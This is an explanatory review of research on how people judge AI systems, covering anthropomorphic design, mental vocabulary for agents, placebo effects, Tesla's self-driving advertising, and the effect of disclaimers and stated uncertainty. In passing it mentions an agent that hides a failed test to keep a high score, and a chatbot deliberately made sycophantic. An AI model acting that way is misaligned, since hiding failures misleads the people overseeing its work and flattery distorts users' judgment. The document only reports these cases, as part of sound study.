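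Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 3,500 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in their own languages (*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, 2025). In the first of two studies, 1,100 people talked with it for about four minutes. Afterward, 68% rated it as humanlike, 90% as intelligent and 75% as conscious. The 75% figure is hard to reconcile with the median American's estimate in 2024 of a 5% chance that any AI system had subjective experience. The consciousness ratings may not reflect a considered belief. When the researchers asked people to describe what had seemed human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23% the speed of the replies.

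In the second study, the researchers varied the chatbot's behavior for 2,400 people in six countries. The most humanlike version had a human name and icon, replied at varying speeds in informal language, and was warm and curious about the user. The least humanlike version was neutral and factual, with a robot icon. The humanlike version raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but did not significantly change ratings of its intelligence, competence or consciousness. It did not raise trust in every country, and the researchers found that a design that builds trust in one country may reduce it in another.

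Claiming to have feelings or relationships may even make people think less of a chatbot. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports Americans' ratings of companion chatbots in synthetic conversations. When a chatbot claimed to have desires or a body, people had less confidence in its competence. When it made claims about its relationship with the user, they liked it less, trusted it less and found it less humanlike. But reminders that it was an AI also reduced confidence in its competence, so the results don't support having a chatbot repeatedly deny that it is human.

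The overall effect of such behavior was clear only among women. Men and the younger half of participants showed no significant effects. Judging a conversation also differs from talking with a chatbot one has used for months, and people who choose a companion chatbot may react differently from people paid to rate one.

Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming that may explain why claims to have feelings do little to increase trust. People who thought ChatGPT had more knowledge, memory and reasoning ability were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with emotions were, if anything, slightly less likely to. The study can't show that these beliefs caused the behavior, since people who find ChatGPT's advice good may conclude that it knows a lot. If the beliefs did cause it, saying that a chatbot "knows" or "understands" is more likely to lead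 to overreliance than saying it "feels", whether a journalist or the chatbot says so.

### When a mental word is the best description

Some researchers defend using mental vocabulary for machines without claiming that machines have minds. Freire and colleagues retell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program. The practical way to predict its next move is to suppose that it "wants" to protect its queen. A full description of its code would be more literal, but no opponent could use it during a game.

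*Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, defends words such as "deceive" on the same grounds. A person who reads the first half of an agent's record and attributes a goal to the agent can predict the second half far better than a person who does not. On this view, a mental word is often the shortest accurate description, and replacing it loses information. For example, a manager learns more from "The agent hid the failed test" than from a list of the files that the agent changed.

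A weakness of explaining behavior by goals is that several goals can fit the same behavior, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out. People can assume that a dog wants food, but they agree much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. Suppose an agent hides a failed test. One observer concludes that it wants to please its user, and another that it wants a high score. Both goals explain what happened, but they predict different behavior when the user asks for an honest report and the score depends on hiding the failure.

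*AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further in defending humanlike descriptions. It argues that, on many philosophical accounts of belief and desire, AI agents built on language models can have both, so "the agent believes" could be literally true. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't show that the model feels anything, but an emotion word may refer to something researchers can measure inside it.

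The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Freire and colleagues accept mental terms as useful shorthand when the writer makes clear what they cover. McDermott objected to a name like "UNDERSTAND" only "until proven innocent", so tests could justify it. In 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* fairly stated that AI systems were far from matching the general abilities that benchmark names suggest. That is much less true of the models of late 2026, at least for questions they can answer in text. A plain description such as "predicts the next word" can also lead readers to underestimate these models.

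Researchers could test the defenders' claim by showing people the first half of an agent's record, described in mental terms to one group and in mechanical terms to another, and seeing which group better predicts the second half. Testing the critics' claim requires measuring the calibration gap after each wording, which none of these experiments did.

Humanlike wording that raises readers' expectations could make them less accurate for one model and more accurate for its successor. Suppose readers of a plain description expect a model to get 75% of tax questions right, and readers told that it "reasons about tax law" expect 85%. If the model gets 70% right, the humanlike wording increases the error in their expectations from 5 points to 15. If a newer model gets 90% right, the same wording reduces the error from 15 points to 5.

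## Does using an AI system correct what its publicity promised?

Experiments published between 2022 and 2026 suggest that using an AI system only partly corrects people's mistaken expectations of it. Their opinions become more accurate when they can quickly see whether the system has succeeded. When they can't, people keep much of their first impression, and in one experiment a little practice made their judgment of AI worse.

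### One model, three descriptions

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 American online workers read a landing page about a chatbot and then use one. The chatbot ran on one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5 from OpenAI, or Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. The page gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants read about the model they would use, a third about a stronger one from the same company, and a third about a weaker one. Everyone had to pass a three-question check about the page before starting.

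| Group | Perceived intelligence before use (out of 7) | Usefulness and ease before use (out of 5) | Models the group actually used | Ratings after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 5.46 | 4.21 | Two thirds weakest, one third middle | Fell |
| Matched | 5.33 | 4.05 | One third each | Fell slightly |
| Undersold | 4.79 | 3.96 | One third middle, two thirds strongest | Rose |

In this experiment, overselling a model raised its perceived intelligence by only 0.13 points over the accurate description, which could easily be chance, while underselling lowered it by 0.54. People who used chatbots often were not noticeably harder to influence.

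The participants then spent at least five minutes on each of three tasks. They prompted the chatbot for an image that matched a target picture as closely as possible, wrote a message to a prospective employer, and made funny acronyms out of sets of letters, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. Afterward, they rated the chatbot again. The less accurate the page had been, the more people revised their ratings, so the gap between the oversold and undersold groups narrowed but did not close.

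The study's design makes this result more striking. The strongest model can't be oversold and the weakest can't be undersold, so the oversold group worked mostly with weak models and the undersold group mostly with strong ones. If use had fully corrected the first impression, the undersold group should have ended with the higher opinion. However, Morabito and colleagues report no statistical test of the remaining gap, so it may be small.

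The quality of people's work depended mainly on which model they actually used. GPT-5 graded the submissions, and each step up in model strength raised the grade by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in how the model was described, from undersold to matched to oversold, raised it by 0.14, which could be due to chance. The grades are rough, because GPT-5 agreed with human graders only about as well as the graders agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.30 in both cases). The experiment could therefore have missed a modest effect of the description on quality.

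Participants' grades did not predict how their opinion of the chatbot changed, but whether they said it had met their expectations did, and so did whether they had come to feel more capable of doing the tasks with it. The link with expectations is not very surprising, since someone who says that a chatbot fell short will naturally rate it lower than before. The lack of a link with grades is more informative, though each participant used only one model and so couldn't easily tell whether a better one would have written funnier acronyms.

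On the acronyms, the oversold group sent more and shorter messages, and their submissions stayed closer to the chatbot's wording. The undersold group more often built on the chatbot's suggestions. Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the landing page, but the oversold group may have asked again more often because its models were weaker.

### What user ratings measure

Developers and researchers often compare models by asking users which they prefer. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard built on millions of votes. Morabito and colleagues argue that such preference data measure both how good a model is and how well its publicity managed users' expectations.

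The argument is strongest where users know which model they are rating, as in a satisfaction survey or a company's trial of a new tool. Suppose a company gives a chatbot a grander name and changes nothing else. If the name raises users' initial ratings of its intelligence by 0.67 points, the initial gap between the oversold and undersold groups, and use removes two thirds of that increase, the survey will still show a gain of 0.22 points. A manager would read this as an improvement in the product.

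Chatbot Arena is less exposed to publicity, because its users compare two answers and vote before they see the models' names. A landing page can sway them only if they recognize a model by its style, which Morabito and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness of any anonymous test. Participants in their experiment never compared two answers, so it doesn't show how much reputation affects such votes. Leaderboards can also become publicity. The reasoning and creativity scores on the landing pages came from the models' Arena rankings.

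The experiment has other limits. Only nine people tried each combination of model and description, in a single session, and by July 2026 newer models had overtaken all six that were tested. Participants passed a quiz on the product page before using the product, which few people do outside a laboratory, so the page probably influenced them more than a typical advertisement would. But real users see the same claims many times and may already have strong opinions about a company. Nobody has followed users for months to see which of these differences matters more.

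### Help from an AI that did not exist

Other researchers tell people that an AI is helping them when it isn't, much as doctors give some patients a placebo in a drug trial, so any help that people report must be imaginary.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments with word puzzles, with 369 and 100 participants. Some participants read that an AI would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty to suit them. They expected to do better with this support, and after solving the puzzles they still thought it had helped, although their error rates were no different.

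Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to make some participants expect an AI to worsen their performance. A letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants had to pick it from a pair such as E and F. They did this 200 times without AI and 200 times with an AI that supposedly adjusted the pace to their stress level, measured by electrodes on their fingers. Half of the 64 participants read that the AI had improved earlier users' performance. The others read that it had "decreased task performance" and was unreliable and risky.

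Both groups expected the AI to help. Participants estimated their scores before and after the task, and these estimates averaged about 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. They underestimated both scores, which were actually about 180 and 179. They also thought the AI was worth 13 extra correct answers, when the real difference was about one.

Using the AI partly corrected participants' belief that it would make them faster. On a scale where 50 meant the AI made no difference to speed and 100 meant it made people faster, the average answer fell from 62 before the task to 55 after it. About 60% of the imagined speedup had disappeared after roughly 17 minutes, although participants were not shown their scores during the main task.

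Participants were slightly faster when they thought the AI was on, by 7 thousandths of a second per letter, or about 1%. Kloft and colleagues treat this as a placebo effect, in which belief in the AI improves people's performance. But the speedup was no smaller among people who said afterward that they had not believed in the AI, so belief is a doubtful explanation.

The finding that a bad description doesn't lower expectations is also weaker than it looks. Participants who had read the negative description rated the AI's help nearly half a point lower on a seven-point scale. This fell just short of the researchers' threshold for a reliable difference, and with only 64 people they could easily have missed a real difference. In a follow-up online study, 90 people all read the negative description, but none of them did the task.

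| | Expected speed with the AI (50 = no difference) | Extra correct answers expected from the AI, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Could continue without understanding the description | 70 | 20 |
| Had to answer questions about it correctly first | 61 | 3 |

Many people in the first group had probably skimmed the warning. Those who had to understand it no longer expected more correct answers, but they still expected the system to make them faster, even though they had just confirmed that it would slow them down. They may have trusted their general opinion of AI over a paragraph about one product.

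"AI washing" means exaggerating the AI in a product. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets three times with the same office mouse. It was presented once as an ordinary mouse, once as having "predictive AI", and once as being steered by an AI that used signals from a sensor under the student's other hand.

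| Mouse | Expected performance (1–7) | Measured speed and accuracy (bits per second) | Wrong clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.61 | 5.54 | 9.0% |
| "Predictive AI" | 5.57 | 5.57 | 8.2% |
| "Biosensor AI" | 5.64 | 5.60 | 9.0% |

After use, students' ratings of the mouse's usability and their own workload did not differ reliably between the three conditions. It is unclear whether use had corrected the inflated expectation, because von Felten and colleagues asked students how well they thought they would perform compared with the other versions only before they used the mouse. In interviews, students described the "predictive" mouse as "smoother" and "faster", and none suspected a trick, even when asked about deception.

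The students could feel the mouse moving, but they couldn't measure how they would have done without the supposed AI. Someone comparing two versions of a real chatbot is in a similar position. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, a release from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, suggests, based on the letter experiment, that the placebo effect can amplify or hide subtle differences between language models.

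### Seconds saved and seconds imagined

People can also overestimate what a working AI does for them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, a May 2026 study, 600 Americans predicted how long short tasks would take with and without help from GPT-4o. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist, and summarizing a short story in one sentence. About 1,000 people, including 307 of the predictors, did the tasks while a hidden timer ran.

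| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but the AI's badly. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than people had predicted for the whole task. On the easiest tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower. AI reduced mental effort by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, less than the 0.90 people had predicted.

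A newer model would probably not change the result much, because most of the time went on typing the request and reading the reply, which a better answer doesn't shorten. The comparison covers only time and effort, since the researchers discarded wrong and careless answers. The result doesn't apply to longer jobs, because every task took less than five minutes to do alone.

The researchers then tested whether practice improves people's judgment. They randomly assigned 592 people to do two tasks with AI, do two tasks alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had practiced with AI used it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The questionnaire group used AI about as often as those who had worked alone, so working alone had not made people less likely to use it.

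The easy tasks were faster to do alone, but people who had practiced with AI were also less likely to agree with this. Using a chatbot twice had made their beliefs less accurate, perhaps partly because they had no clock and couldn't see how long the tasks would have taken without AI.

The evidence that practice distorts judgment is weaker than the evidence that it increases use. People gave their opinion about speed only after choosing whether to use AI on the last two tasks, so some may have been justifying their choice. Habit could also explain why they kept using it. Two tasks in one sitting can't show the effects of a year of use, though even a year might not correct people's judgment much if they didn't time their work.

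### The car that would drive itself

Driver assistance tests the same question outside the laboratory, with more serious consequences. Tesla sold systems called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" that could steer, brake and accelerate but needed a driver to watch the road. From May 2021, its website also described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers.

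The California DMV formally accused Tesla of misleading advertising. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reported that an administrative judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2024. A five-day hearing followed in July 2025. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the judge's finding that both names were misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave the company 60 days to stop misusing the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would take effect.

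According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* (2026), the judge placed "Autopilot" in "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading buyers through ambiguity, but called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The distinction makes sense, because a buyer who knows that an aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot could understand "Autopilot" correctly, while the word "full" allows no such reading.

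On February 17, 2026, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licenses. Tesla had already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On February 13, Tesla had signed a complaint asking a court to throw out the DMV's finding that it had advertised falsely. *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the complaint went to the Los Angeles County Superior Court. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

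Tesla's main argument is that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars could safely drive without a person at the wheel. That is a fair objection, since a false name doesn't always mislead buyers. But Tesla's own polling expert surveyed buyers for the hearing, and according to Electrek, about a third were at least partly confused by the names. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, and its report doesn't include how long those buyers had been driving the cars, so it doesn't show whether driving had corrected anyone's beliefs.

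A separate case shows how hard it is to prove what buyers believed. On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California sue as a group over self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* explains that the court did so because there was no proof that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. The ruling doesn't mean the statement was true.

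Driving a Tesla with Full Self-Driving quickly corrects some beliefs about it. An owner learns on the first trip whether the car can change lanes or stop at a light, but it is much harder to learn from driving how reliably it does so. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas after linking 58 incidents to the system, including 14 crashes, Electrek reports. The investigation covers cases where cars ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes. The 58 incidents amount to about one for every 50,000 cars. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher, only about one car in 500 would have had one, and many owners may rarely switch the system on. Almost everyone else has had only trips that seemed to confirm that the car doesn't need watching.

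### When failures are visible

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. If a system fails at random with probability p on each use, the chance that a user sees no failure in n uses is:

chance of a clean record = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Failure rate | No failure in 20 uses | No failure in 200 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 10% | 12% | Almost 0 |
| 2% | 67% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% |

People who use an AI system discover frequent failures quickly and rare ones slowly. Someone who believes that a chatbot never errs will learn otherwise within a day if it fails three times in ten. If it fails once in fifty, most people will see no error in their first twenty questions and will keep the belief. Twenty correct answers are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that fails one time in seven would still produce them about 5% of the time. As AI systems improve, more of the remaining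 inflated beliefs will be about rare failures, and ordinary use is worst at correcting those beliefs.

The table's figures also hold only if people notice every failure. If a user spots only half the errors of a system that is wrong 10% of the time, it will seem to her to be wrong 5% of the time, and her chance of seeing no errors in 20 questions rises from 12% to 36%. An arithmetic mistake in a bill comes to light when the customer complains, but an invented detail in a summary of a report may never be noticed. In Dreyfuss and Raux's 60-problem experiment, most participants learned to divide the work sensibly between people and AI, but they saw after every problem whether their choice had succeeded. Biswas and colleagues found that even with such feedback, people revise their beliefs only about half as far as they should.

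Using an AI system can't correct people's overly low opinion of it if they don't use it, like the firm that gives up on AI in Dreyfuss and Raux's model. In the landing-page experiment, participants whose page undersold the chatbot kept using it because the researchers paid them to, and so raised their opinion of it. Someone who tried a weak chatbot in 2023 and gave up wasn't paid to continue, and hasn't seen the improvements since.

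Users can get the missing feedback themselves with little effort. To find out whether a chatbot saves time on routine emails, a person can write ten with it and ten without it, in random order, and time each one. To find out how often it is wrong about tax, she can ask it twenty questions whose answers she already knows. Twenty correct answers would not show that its error rate is below one in a hundred, so for rarer errors she would have to rely on someone who can run thousands of tests.

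## Do warnings and statements of uncertainty reduce misplaced trust?

Few people will test a chatbot with twenty questions whose answers they already know, and without a check like that they can keep trusting a bad assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes two experiments with assistants whose past advice had been helpful, unhelpful or mixed. When people learned whether the advice was right, they came to rely on the three assistants to different degrees. When a group of psychology students got no feedback, they followed all three about equally, and more practice did not change this.

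Developers can also tell users directly that an AI makes mistakes. The simplest way is a general disclaimer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" in the chat window. A more specific warning names a task or a flaw, such as flattery. Each answer can also include a statement of the model's confidence. These messages help only if people notice them, understand how they apply to the answer they are reading, and act on them, usually by checking the answer. If half of the people who reached each step completed it, only one in eight users would act on the message.

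Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of people who used AI for tasks such as shopping or medical questions. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the AI's answers, but few measured whether people became skeptical of the answers or tried to check them, so when a warning fails, the results rarely show which step went wrong.

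### Less trust or better judgment

A warning can lower people's trust in an AI system without helping them use it better. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user accepts 95% of both the right and the wrong answers. A warning might make her more reluctant to accept any answer. A more useful warning would make her reject half of the wrong answers without changing how she treats the right ones.

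| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 76 | 19 | 95 |
| Warning that lowers trust in every answer | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Warning that lowers trust in wrong answers | 76 | 10 | 86 |

The blanket warning lowers the user's trust more, but it leads her to reject 16 right answers along with four wrong ones. With the selective warning, she rejects nine wrong answers and no right ones. A researcher who recorded only how many answers she accepted would conclude that the blanket warning worked better.

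The blanket warning can still improve her calibration. If the model succeeds 80% of the time and the warning lowers her estimate from 95% to 75%, she goes from overestimating it by 15 points to underestimating it by 5. But like humanlike wording, a warning that corrects her about one model can mislead her about its successor. Being able to tell right answers from wrong ones helps with any model.

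### The notice that never changes

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the best-known disclaimer on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases, choosing between two possible diagnoses for each, then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the diagnosis they had rejected. Half of the students also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

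The title slightly overstates the evidence. The estimate is so imprecise that the notice could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people usually give an adviser in such experiments, so there was little trust for a notice to reduce. The researchers had deliberately made every case ambiguous, so neither diagnosis was wrong and the trial can't show whether the notice helps people reject bad advice.

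In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested responses to good and bad advice separately. They gave 400 Americans two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose LSAT advice that was wrong about half the time. One group saw the advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information", another saw it with the words the model had been least sure of highlighted, and a third got advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

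The researchers looked at cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer, and compared how often people switched to it when it was right and when it was wrong:

reliance ratio = share of right advice followed ÷ share of wrong advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the measured shares. They show how many of 100 disagreements would end in a right decision, meaning that the person followed right advice or rejected wrong advice.

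| Advice on the LSAT questions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Reliance ratio | Right decisions if the advice is right half the time | Right decisions if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 55 | 64 |
| With the disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 64 | 70 |
| With unsure words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 57 | 53 |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 61 | 59 |

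Highlighting slightly improves decisions when the advice is poor and makes them considerably worse when the advice is good, because people reject more of both good and bad advice. The last column assumes that people would treat a better adviser the same way, which may not be true. The disclaimer is the only addition that looks useful in both cases, and this is the best result for a fixed disclaimer in any of these trials.

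The improvement in this ratio is also fragile because it rests on two LSAT questions. It was the only one of the study's twelve comparisons of the ratio to reach statistical significance, which could easily happen by chance. The disclaimer did not reliably improve the ratio in the jar task. Participants finished in about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues warn that people who see the same notice for months may learn to ignore it.

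None of these trials followed users for long enough to test that. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small exploratory study, asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs of advice that had a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end in small or bold type, or no disclaimer. Placement didn't significantly change how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, so the question can't have measured influence very well. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence.

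A fixed notice is also the same whether a model usually declines to answer questions it can't answer correctly or guesses on most of them. Even a user who understood the notice and wanted to act on it would still not know which answers to check.

### The disappearing medical disclaimer

Models used to put disclaimers in their answers too, mostly on medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025, three times each. The share of answers with an explicit statement that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

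The fall in disclaimers is real, but it is less steep than it looks. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers on mental health and 0.3% of those on the safety of medicines. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which is probably more useful to a patient than a reminder that the chatbot is an AI. They also sent their questions through a programming interface, so their counts leave out any notice that a chatbot's app displays.

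Their figures for medical images are harder to accept. They report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but one of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included disclaimers in 69% of its answers about chest X-rays and about 26% of those about mammograms and skin photographs. The average across the four models is about 10%.

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer. They did not test whether disclaimers affect patients, and the trials of fixed notices suggest that repeating the same sentence on every answer would change little. Their other proposal, to adapt disclaimers to the seriousness of the question, is more promising. The models already did this to some extent, adding more disclaimers to answers about images that showed signs of disease than to answers about normal ones.

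Trusting wrong answers is also only one of the problems patients have with chatbots. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomized study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some with the help of GPT-4o or another model from the same period. The models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. A disclaimer would not help someone who fails to get a correct answer that the model could have given.

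Organizations may also post disclaimers to limit their legal liability. Blanchard and colleagues think this protection is limited. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though correct information was available elsewhere on its website.

### Warnings about flattery

A warning that names a flaw gives people more information. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and flatter them even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable.

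One group saw no label above the chat. A second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", a kind of label some legislators have proposed. The third group's label added that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong", and the fourth group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome, including trust. Both warnings about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot and ratings of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw these warnings were about as convinced they had been in the right as people who saw no label, and were no more willing to apologize or make amends.

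Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence. Their data support this less firmly than the paper's title implies. After the two warnings, people's conviction that they were right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as their ratings of objectivity (0.11 after each), but only the fall in objectivity was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. The warnings about flattery met this standard in only one of four comparisons. They could still have a small benefit, but not a large one.

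Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning would also lower trust in one that gave honest advice. If the warning did, a developer that fixed the flattery but kept the warning would discourage people from listening to good advice.

### Warnings about political bias

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found a larger effect on people's beliefs. Between December 17, 2025 and January 4, 2026, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1). Each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

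Before the conversation, some participants read a general notice that AI systems may be biased. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing political party. A third group also read about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Everyone else saw a blank screen.

| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
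|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Training data favors the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's ties to that party | 0.86 | 28% |

The estimated loss is 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. The general notice made no detectable difference, much like the fixed disclaimer in the medical students' trial. Of the people who saw no warning, 34.4% gave up the mistaken belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. For every hundred people who saw the strongest warning, about twelve kept a belief they would otherwise have dropped.

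The warning therefore had a downside, because the chatbot was arguing for the better-supported view, though the same loss of influence would have been a benefit if it had been arguing for a falsehood. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test that case, but the warning would probably weaken sound and unsound arguments alike, since a message about Altman's donations doesn't help a reader tell a sound argument about rent control from an unsound one. The label "mistaken" fits some of the six beliefs better than others. One of them, that the government should cut spending when it has financial difficulties, as a household must, is partly a view about what ought to happen.

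The warnings probably also made some people's beliefs about ChatGPT less accurate. Republicans read that it leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, and both groups became more likely to think it was biased against them. The warnings' statements about Altman were all true, since he has given money to both sides, but the same model can't lean both ways on the same question. In the transcripts, people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. They understood the message and acted on it, but still ended up further from the economists' view.

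Warnings that describe where a system fails have worked better. Blanchard and colleagues report that when Cabrera, Perer and Hong described an AI's typical errors to people working on three kinds of task, the descriptions helped those people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. The same review describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. The video that presented language models as machines fell somewhere between these, since it made viewers warier of self-contradictory answers whether or not those answers were correct.

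A list of typical errors goes out of date with each new model, so a developer has to keep testing to keep the warning accurate. If a user still avoids a task because of a warning about last year's model, the developer has caused that user to underestimate the current one.

### Answers that state their own uncertainty

A model that hedges only when it is unsure gives the user a different message with each answer. The wording has a very strong effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question when it began with one of many phrases, where the alternative was to look the answer up themselves:

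| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, as they would be if about 25 people had judged each phrase. The differences between neighboring rows may therefore be chance, though the difference between 4% and 96% is too large for that. Used well, such phrases would lower trust only where it should be low. But a model that writes "I am certain" before a wrong answer will mislead almost everyone, and people will learn to ignore one that hedges on everything.

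Steyvers and colleagues tested what happens when the wording of explanations follows the model's own probabilities. In a second experiment, with 179 participants, they prompted the models to write each explanation with low, medium or high confidence and at three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate, much as padding made explanations of psychological findings more appealing.

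The researchers then compared the wording with the model's probability for each answer. When the two matched, people's estimates came closer to the models' real accuracy, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a fixed disclaimer can't help them do. The matched wording conveyed information in the model's probabilities that the ordinary explanations had mostly left out.

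Hedges may be less effective when the user has to decide what to do next. Blanchard and colleagues list an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which an AI search engine answered medical questions with hedges, either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", or in an impersonal form. Participants could also use other sources. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that those who searched the web agreed blindly with the AI less often and answered more accurately. But people with access to the AI were less accurate overall than people without it. Hedging evidently did not make up for the harm done by wrong answers, at least for that engine.

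### Whether the stated confidence is right

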